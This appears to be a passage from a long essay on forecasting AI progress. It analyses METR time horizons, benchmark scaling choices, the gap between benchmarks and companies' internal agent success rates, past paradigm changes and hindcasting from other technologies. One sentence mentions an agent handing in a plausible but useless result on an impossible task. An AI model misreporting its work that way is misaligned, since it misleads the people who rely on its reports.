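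Whether the ECI line is straight depends on the choice of σ, the function that relates capability to benchmark scores. With the σ used for the ECI, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as much capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the two steps equal. It fitted the data equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which function is right. Lewis thinks this matters little for the broad trend, since even a simple ranking of the models produces a similar trend.

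Lewis is more worried about changes in the tests. Ho and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and METR's horizons began growing faster at about the same time. The agreement between these two measures may be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems, because changes in the tests could make the same rate of progress look faster on both. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared in that period, when companies were starting to build reasoning models. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones.

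In principle, the *α* in the formula corrects for this, but only if σ has the right shape for every benchmark, which nobody has shown. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and an actual acceleration would produce much the same data. On artificial data with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations still reported one 38% of the time on average.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps

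Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by reanalyzing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted one flexible curve relating human time to task difficulty for all the models, where METR had used a straight line.

Outside the flat region, the curve was close to straight. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. A model whose horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes may have improved only slightly.

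Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line had smoothed over the flat region. For models with horizons in that region, METR's chart may track ability better than it tracks the length of tasks they could complete.

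The flat region mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide. But the finding still matters for predicting when the horizon will reach a working month (167 hours), because the tasks in this data took people no more than 30 hours, and the curve may not stay straight for longer tasks. If each further doubling of task length adds only half the usual difficulty, the horizon grows from 27 to 167 hours in fewer than five months instead of 9.5, and reaches a working month in April 2027. If each doubling adds twice the usual difficulty, it takes until June 2028. Both dates assume that ability keeps growing at the same rate.

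### Choosing a measure without assuming the answer

Forecasters can usually find a scale on which progress looks steady or sudden, whichever they expect. Choosing the measure that gives the straightest line only builds in the assumption that progress is steady. It is better to judge a measure by how well it predicts results that played no part in choosing it.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the curves on held-out tasks. They sorted METR's tasks into 79 families of related tasks and divided the families into five groups. They fitted each curve to four groups and used it to predict success on the fifth, repeating this for every group. They kept families together so that a curve couldn't do well merely because it had been fitted to almost the same task. Their curves were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used, though for most individual models the difference was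 too small to be sure of.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests checking how well a measure predicts the order in which models will solve different tasks. Stretching or compressing the axis doesn't affect this test, because it leaves the order unchanged. If human time measures difficulty well, AI should usually solve one-day tasks before one-week tasks. Human time would predict the order poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

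A forecaster should also fix the measure, the starting date and the rule for extending the trend before seeing the new results. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scoring rules and ten families of models. That gives tens of thousands of combinations, so someone who searches them all for a jump, or for a smooth curve, will probably find one by chance. The starting date matters too. When Ho and colleagues included their sparse data from before 2023, their estimate of how fast the best models' capability grew fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

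Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Their forecast from late 2025 has done better so far. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Growth of 7.6-fold a year would bring that to about 29 hours in November 2026, and their confidence interval gives a range of 18 to 50 hours. METR reported 27 hours, but it had switched to a new set of tasks by then, so some of the agreement may be luck.

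## Checking whether the tested tasks stand for real work

A correct forecast of a trend can still mislead people who apply it to something the trend doesn't measure. If the time horizon reaches 167 hours in September 2027, models will complete month-long tasks like METR's about half the time. A software company wants to know whether they will complete a month of its own work, which depends on *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. METR measured performance on tests, but people also use its chart to make claims about jobs. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how researchers and businesspeople share the chart on social media, often implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

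### Test conditions and working conditions

METR mostly uses tasks with a clear goal, where the instructions and files contain everything needed and a computer can check the answer. The tasks involve no other people. An employee, by contrast, often has to find out what the customer wants, remember why a colleague wrote the code in an odd way, and persuade a reviewer that a change is an improvement, perhaps while other people are editing the same program.

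Epoch AI used email to show how much context matters. In 2025 language models could already write a plausible email much faster than a person, but people still wrote their own. The right reply to a message about a possible job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Even a better model would need to be given this information. Access to the person's calendar would provide some of it, so part of the gap between tests and work could close quickly once firms connect models to the right information.

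Kwa, West and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such differences in METR's original time-horizon paper. They listed 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as a situation that changes during the task, and counted how many each task had. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth. However, no task had more than eight of the features, so the paper only compared fairly clean tasks with very clean ones.

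The subject of the tasks matters too. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that a time-horizon chart based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The calculation depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time. Even if that link holds, such a horizon in chess would not have meant that those computers could do a day of office work.

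METR itself compared domains in July 2025 and found that horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, people succeeded about 73% of the time on OSWorld, a set of such tasks, and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of spring 2025 scored a little over 40%. Models of that time had horizons of an hour or more on METR's software tasks.

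A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, visual computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months. The gap may have changed since 2025, but it was large even though both kinds of task are done on a computer and have clear goals.

### Work that depends on judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks related to AI research. In the evaluation-design task, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

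The models are improving at this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently come close to METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

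Progress may be slower on tasks that require judgment, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell immediately whether an attempt succeeded, and a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. If reinforcement learning caused much of the recent acceleration on METR's tasks, progress in judgment may not have accelerated as much. A month-long project usually involves many decisions that depend on judgment.

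### How often agents succeed at OpenAI's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) includes data on tasks that the company's researchers delegated to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that the agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

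A great advantage of these tasks is that somebody needed the results, but OpenAI didn't design them as a test. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it had used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and left out attempts whose outcome was uncertain. If those attempts were mostly failures, the true success rate was lower. Over the previous six months, people had also intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

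Researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the rise in agents' success rate may have come from better choices about which tasks to hand over. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task and checks went from 30% to 60% of the total, overall success would rise from 41% to 57% without agents improving at either. The change in delegation could also have hidden progress, since OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before.

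For a rough comparison with METR's figures, we can treat the tasks in each of the two length bands as taking the band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and apply METR's formula relating success to task length. This gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. METR's November figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the October estimate.

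### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam compares tests with real work at an 80% success rate and finds a larger gap. Naam infers models' horizons on METR's tasks from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

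The rough calculation from OpenAI's two bands also gives 80% horizons of about 13 minutes for March and 16 minutes for October, which implies a doubling time of 19 months. This growth rate is very uncertain because 15-minute tasks are far shorter than any in the two bands. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. The same change would barely affect the 50% horizon. Claims about growth at 80% therefore need a lot of data on short tasks.

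Critics of Naam's comparison say the ECI may be the wrong index. Lewis likens it to IQ because the size of its intervals depends on modelling assumptions. Small errors on the index also become large errors in hours. With the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, overestimating a model's capability by 0.3 units triples its estimated horizon.

The objection has some force. Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon. But METR measured about 27 hours in November at only 50% success. Judging by earlier models, the 80% horizon would have been between 2.6 and 5 hours. Naam's figures imply 12 to 16 minutes for OpenAI, so the gap would be 10- to 25-fold, which is much smaller than 133-fold but still large.

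Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do at work. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which comes from comparing OpenAI's internal results with the best models from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because there Naam compared OpenAI's results with the benchmark scores of OpenAI's own models.

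Outsiders can't check how far ahead Anthropic is in real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic has published one measure of its own. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

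Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no access to, or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length. Excluding that fifth from the two-band calculation raises the October 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, and a change of that size would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

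This is the most serious of the three objections, because METR tries to exclude such tasks and an employer can't. Still, a good employee would soon report that a task was impossible, and an agent that hands in a plausible but useless result has failed at part of the job. OpenAI could find out how much this matters by giving its researchers a sample of the tasks that agents failed. Epoch AI points out that METR's human testers also failed about half of the one-hour tasks, in some cases because they lacked the expertise or were paid in a way that rewarded giving up early.

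### A fixed delay or a growing one

If the horizon for real work is always a fixed fraction of the horizon on METR's tasks, it will reach any given length a fixed time later. If the gap is *g*-fold and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the delay is 3.6 × log₂(*g*) months. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which means a delay of 18 months. A 12-fold gap means a delay of 13 months.

The delay may be a little shorter than this, because most of the first of the five doublings, from 16 to 32 minutes, falls in the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes.

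If the horizon for real work also grows more slowly, the delay gets longer with every doubling. Suppose a 33-fold gap applies at 50% success, so that the real-work horizon in November 2026 was about 49 minutes. The dates for reaching a working month and a working year of 2,000 hours would be:

| Horizon | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
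| Real work, constant gap | 3.6 months | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| Real work, slower growth | 7 months | May 2031 | June 2033 |

If the gap is constant, real work lags by 18 months for both month-long and year-long projects. If real-work growth is slower, the lag is 44 months for month-long projects and 56 months for year-long ones, and it can grow without limit. Someone who accepts Naam's 33-fold figure could therefore still expect AI to do month-long projects before the end of the decade, but not if Naam is also right that real-work growth is much slower.

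The estimates from OpenAI's two bands fall between these cases. A 50% horizon of 2.2 hours that doubles every five months reaches 167 hours around May 2029. This is a better guess than September 2027 for ordinary work at an AI company, although it depends on only two dates, and the mix of tasks changed between them.

### Data that could settle it

The clearest evidence would come from running every new model on the same real tasks. A company could save a few hundred requests from its staff, together with the code and documents as they stood at the time, and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It could then calculate the ratio of each model's horizon on METR's tasks to its horizon on the saved ones. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio stays near 33. If the real-work horizon doubles only every seven months, the ratio rises to about 64 in that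 time, which is large enough to notice. The company would have to keep the saved tasks out of training and replace some of them as the work changed.

OpenAI could do part of this check with the data it already has. It could publish success rates for each type and length of task, so that others could recalculate the trend with the mix of tasks held fixed. It could also report how often its researchers succeed at similar tasks, which would show whether 80% is a reasonable standard.

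People outside the companies can look at what AI-assisted work produces. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had sped up. It found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of training a small language model, even though language models had contributed to two of the seven. Computers can easily check results in all of these fields, so the difference between checkable work and judgment can't fully explain where benchmark gains carry over. These records also depend on how many people are looking for improvements and how many improvements are left to find, so they can show a change in the pace of discovery but can't be used to calculate a time horizon for real work.

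## Checking whether trends survived earlier changes of method

Every projection so far, whether for METR's tasks or for a company's own work, assumes that the trend will outlast the methods now in use. AI has already gone through several paradigm changes, or changes in the basic method of building it, and people who extrapolate often say that the trends continued through them. If they did, the next paradigm change is less of a threat to a forecast.

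A curve can keep going in different ways. On a logarithmic chart, the line may keep its old slope after the change, take a new slope, or jump to a higher level. Suppose a new method arrives *T* months after November 2026. From then on, the time horizon *H* after *t* months is given by

log₂ *H* = log₂ 27 + *T*/3.6 + *k* + (*t* − *T*)/*d*

where *k* is the size of the jump in doublings and *d* is the new doubling time in months. For a method that arrives in March 2027 (*T* = 4), the dates would be:

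| Effect of the new method | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0, *d* = 3.6) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Doubles the horizon once (*k* = 1, *d* = 3.6) | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| Makes growth twice as fast (*k* = 0, *d* = 1.8) | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Makes growth half as fast (*k* = 0, *d* = 7.2) | February 2028 | April 2030 |

The jump brings both dates forward by 3.6 months. A new slope matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks.

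### Kurzweil's five technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that trends survive changes of method. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted how much calculation a fixed sum of money could buy over the twentieth century. Computing machines used five technologies in turn during that period: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology followed an S-curve, and that as one approached its limit, the pressure to find a replacement produced the next. In his account, this kept calculation per dollar growing exponentially even though no single technology sustained that growth.

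Kurzweil reported that the slope steepened, with the doubling time falling from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years until 1966 and one year by the time he wrote. The economist William Nordhaus, who studied a longer record of computing costs in 2007, found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones. So even in the standard example of a trend that continued through paradigm changes, a forecaster who extended the slope of the 1930s would have greatly underestimated later progress.

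The pace of 2001 didn't last either. At the recent rate, the performance per dollar of AI chips takes about 21 months to double. These chips are still integrated circuits, so the comparison suggests that a slope can change a lot without any new hardware technology, although Kurzweil's chart covers different machines.

### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems released between 1952 and 2022. Until 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to Moore's law. From 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), it doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, compute grew by a factor of about 40 million over the following 12 years, when the old rate would have given a factor of about 110.

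The slope changed without a visible jump. The estimate for the early period is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, but its uncertainty range of 17 to 29 months is small compared with the change.

In late 2015, a group of very large systems began to appear, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend predicted, or three to five years of growth at the usual rate. Sevilla and colleagues attribute this jump to companies' larger budgets, so a break in a trend need not come from a new method. Compute for these large systems then doubled more slowly, about every ten months, though this estimate is based on only 16 systems.

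They also say that the data can be read in other ways. They picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that selected them. If the large systems are not separated out, the same data show one trend, with a doubling time of about four months until the end of 2017 and slightly longer afterwards. Earlier studies had treated the data as a single trend and got very different answers. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, and Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Over the next two years, the first rate would give growth of about 130-fold and the second less than twofold.

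### Image recognition and Go

The ImageNet contest, in which programs labelled photographs, is the usual example of a sudden breakthrough. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. The error here is the share of photographs for which none of a program's five best guesses was right:

| Year | Winner's error | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
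| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

The 2012 result looks like a jump followed by slower progress when measured in percentage points. But the error rate fell by at least as large a proportion in two of the next three years, so in relative terms 2012 looks like the start of a faster decline. The relative measure is more useful here because an error rate can't fall below zero. If the error had kept falling by 9% a year, as it did in 2011, it would have been about 18% in 2015, five times the real figure. But that 9% rate comes from just two contests, so we can't be confident what the trend was before AlexNet.

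Go has a longer record. Before AlphaGo, programs needed a handicap of extra stones at the start to beat professionals. MoGo won with nine stones in August 2008 and Zen with four in March 2012, a gain of one stone about every nine months. At that rate, programs would have won without a handicap at around the start of 2015. But progress stalled, and the program Crazy Stone was still winning with four stones in 2013 and 2014. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui without a handicap in October 2015.

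AlphaGo was therefore a large jump compared with the three years before it, but slightly later than the 2008 to 2012 trend implied. These were exhibition games against different professionals, so the exact dates mean little. DeepMind's ratings are firmer evidence of a jump, because AlphaGo was about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, or roughly five amateur ranks. Later versions gained another 1,700 points by January 2017, or about six ranks a year, so the trend seems to have steepened too.

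### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before 2017, the best language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The most common type was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Transformers, which process many tokens at once, then replaced them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes to find out what the switch had contributed to algorithmic progress.

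They measured how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss as the new one. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for LSTMs and *C*^(−*b*) for transformers, where *C* is compute. The gain from switching is proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale and the new method causes a jump in level. If *b* is larger, the gain grows with compute and the new method causes a new slope. If *b* is 15% larger than *a*, for example, the gain nearly triples each time compute grows a thousandfold.

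The experiments pointed to different exponents, with the transformer's advantage growing from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and 352-fold by 2023 even for an early kind of transformer.

An earlier study found that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling their efficiency every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to transformers and from Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data. The smooth yearly trend may therefore have come from a few rare changes whose benefits grew as companies spent more on compute. If compute stopped growing, much of the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too.

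The measured trend also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. For a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary transformers, their advantage stays at about twofold, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a company that already uses transformers gets only the twofold gain.

The large multipliers are uncertain because the biggest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 figure extends its curve to budgets of about 10^22 FLOP. Few people have tuned LSTMs at scale, and better tuning might shrink the gap.

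One result needs much less extrapolation and gives the clearest case of an unchanged slope. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer without four improvements that developers had adopted since 2017, including newer ways of encoding word order and of keeping numbers within a stable range. The old and new versions had nearly identical exponents. The improvements therefore raised the level while barely changing the slope, which is perhaps why nobody calls them a new paradigm.

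### Training on reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) compared doubling times of METR's horizon before and after that change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated them in January on the larger set of tasks:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
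| Redwood Research, August 2025 | Long-run average | about 210 days |
| | 2024 | about 185 days |
| | 2025 up to August | about 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days |
| | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent models | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

On their own, Redwood Research's figures and the November 2026 figure suggest that growth has kept accelerating. With METR's January figures included, the pattern looks more like a single change to a faster slope, because November's doubling time of 110 days is no shorter than the 89 days METR had already found for 2024 and 2025. The longer doubling time isn't evidence of a slowdown, though, because the tasks differ.

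Changing the tasks can by itself change the slope of the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

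The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also have made the change look larger. The horizon was about 6 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The leading models crossed most of the flat region just as reasoning models arrived, so a modest gain in ability could have produced much of the tenfold rise. But the horizon has since grown from one hour to 27 hours, well outside the flat region, and it grew much faster than the old rate.

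Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of whether AI progress jumped to a higher level or took on a new slope. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' scores on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' scores, mainly over the following six months. On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so there was both a jump and a new slope.

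The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on these conditions. However, the results from before reasoning models cover only about a year, which is too short to detect a break reliably. Epoch AI also notes that several other accelerating curves predicted the three faster measures nearly as well.

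The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Ho and colleagues dated the acceleration of the ECI to around April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Break dates are imprecise, but if this one is right, publicly released reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. By late 2026, research done by AI was another possible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic attributes most of a recent doubling in the rate of progress to such research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning.

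### Predictions that the pace would fall back

Several forecasters expected the faster slope to be temporary. Redwood Research thought the August 2025 data fitted a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3, followed by growth near the old rate, and expected doublings about every 170 days for the next two years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that if the boost from reinforcement learning ended soon, it would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The early-2026 prediction of a return to seven-month doublings also assumed that this boost would run out.

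All three arguments have the same structure. If a trend speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, the curve ends up above its old path but parallel to it, which over the long run is the same as a jump. For example, if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, it ends up about 11 times longer than it would have been. That is a one-time gain of two years of progress at the old rate.

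So far the boost has lasted longer than these forecasters expected. In November 2026 the best models were about 13 months ahead of the old seven-month trend, on which the horizon would have reached 27 hours only at the end of 2027. *Redwood Research's AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be considerably faster.

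The 170-day forecast was closer than this suggests. Starting from GPT-5's published horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it implies about 15 hours in November 2026, far below the measured 27 hours. But GPT-5's horizon on METR's January tasks was 3 hours 34 minutes, and starting from there the forecast implies 24 hours. The 3.6-month doubling time is still evidence against the forecast, though someone who compared only the two models could think it nearly right.

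### How much a few cases can support

In these cases, progress after a change of method was at least as fast as before. This supports the weak claim that a new method rarely ends a trend, but not the stronger claim that trends keep their slope, because the major changes mostly brought a new slope, a jump or both. Someone who extended the old trend line through the arrival of deep learning or reasoning models would have underestimated progress.

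Even the weak claim rests on few independent cases. AlexNet, AlphaGo and the growth of training compute all belong to the rise of deep learning. If we count deep learning, transformers and reasoning as three separate changes, none of which slowed progress, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that the next one won't slow it either. The rule assumes that past and future changes are alike and that, before seeing any of them, every success rate was equally likely. With so few cases, the second assumption strongly affects the answer.

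The count is also biased, because people usually decide afterwards what was a paradigm change. If a method has to beat the old trend before anyone calls it a new paradigm, new paradigms will nearly always seem to speed up progress. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national effort to build AI on logic programming and specialized parallel computers. It was as large a change of method as most on the list, but histories of AI progress seldom count it because it never led the field.

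The choice of series adds a similar bias, because researchers tend to extend measures that have a long and orderly past. Sevilla and colleagues found steady growth in training compute for vision and language, but no consistent trend for systems that play games. They estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months for games, but the range was wide enough to include shrinking compute, so someone who had started with games would have had no trend to test. METR chose its measure in 2025 and then worked out the earlier horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its results should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models.

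A fairer test would first list the changes of method, including those that failed, and then check every measure that has enough data before and after each change. Until someone does this, the history is better evidence of what happens when a successful method arrives than of whether one will arrive in time. Progress in Go stalled between 2012 and 2014, which shows that an old method can stop producing gains before its replacement is ready.

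The next paradigm change matters less for the working-month forecast than for longer ones. There have been three major changes in the roughly 15 years since deep learning took off, or one every five years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one between November 2026 and the working-month date of September 2027 is about 15%, and the chance of one before the working-year date of October 2028 is about 31%. Faster research could make such changes more frequent.

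## Using other technologies to judge how long a trend will last

Three major changes of method are too few to show how often a trend in AI breaks, and the measured trends are short. METR's time-horizon series goes back only to 2019, even with the older models it tested in retrospect. Forecasters who want to know how long such trends last have therefore turned to technologies with longer records.

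### Testing forecasts on old technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then fitted a rule to the data up to some past year and compared its predictions with the later costs, a procedure called hindcasting.

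The team tested six rules for predicting a technology's cost. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

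Moore's law and Wright's law forecast about equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year while cumulative production doubled roughly every three years. A fall of 10% a year and a fall of 27% per doubling of cumulative production fit that record equally well. If cumulative production began to double every six years instead, Moore's law would still predict a fall of 10% a year, but Wright's law would predict about 5%. AI forecasters have the same difficulty because compute has grown steadily as AI has improved. Whether they base their forecasts on time or on compute will matter if growth in compute slows.

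Averaging the two rules' forecasts does little to reduce error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one rule overestimates progress, the other usually does too. The choice of technology matters much more than the choice of rule, since forecast errors in Nagy and colleagues' data varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

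### How fast the uncertainty grows

A forecaster who fits a straight line to past data treats each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*_*t* = *y*_(*t*−1) + *μ* + *n*_*t*

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. Nothing pulls the cost back to the old line after a bad year, and the next year simply starts from the new level. The forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it from the latest value. The variance of the error *τ* years ahead is then

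*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Future shocks contribute the *τ* term, and they would accumulate even if the forecaster knew *μ* exactly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from the error in estimating *μ*, which takes the forecast further off with each year ahead. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is about 13*σ*² with 30 yearly changes and 30*σ*² with five. A short series also makes *σ* hard to estimate, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 2 when *m* is five.

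In this model, measuring more often doesn't make the slope more certain, because the estimate of *μ* depends only on the first and last values. Testing ten more AI models in between would help average out METR's measurement errors but would not lengthen the record.

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as expected from the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because good and bad years tended to come in runs. They also left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster halfway through one of those records would not have known to exclude it, so the test probably overstates the accuracy of extrapolation somewhat.

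The formula can be applied to the working-month forecast. If the fast trend began around April 2024, when Ho and colleagues date the acceleration, *m* is only about 2.6 years. That is too short to estimate yearly shocks well, and METR's measurement errors would inflate them, so a forecaster has to borrow *σ* from another technology. A convenient way is to express it in years of normal progress. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with shocks of 0.24, so a typical shock was worth about half a year of progress. Multiplying that by the square root of *τ* + *τ*²/*m* gives a rough error in the date:

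| Source of the shocks | Yearly fall in cost | Typical shock, in years of progress | Error in the working-month date | Error in the working-year date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.5 | 6 months | 10 months |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 0.8 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.5 | 18 months | 32 months |

Each of these is one standard deviation, and the runs of good and bad years would add about 40% to them. The central dates are September 2027 and October 2028. September 2027 is less than ten months after the starting point, so an error of 18 months can only be a delay.

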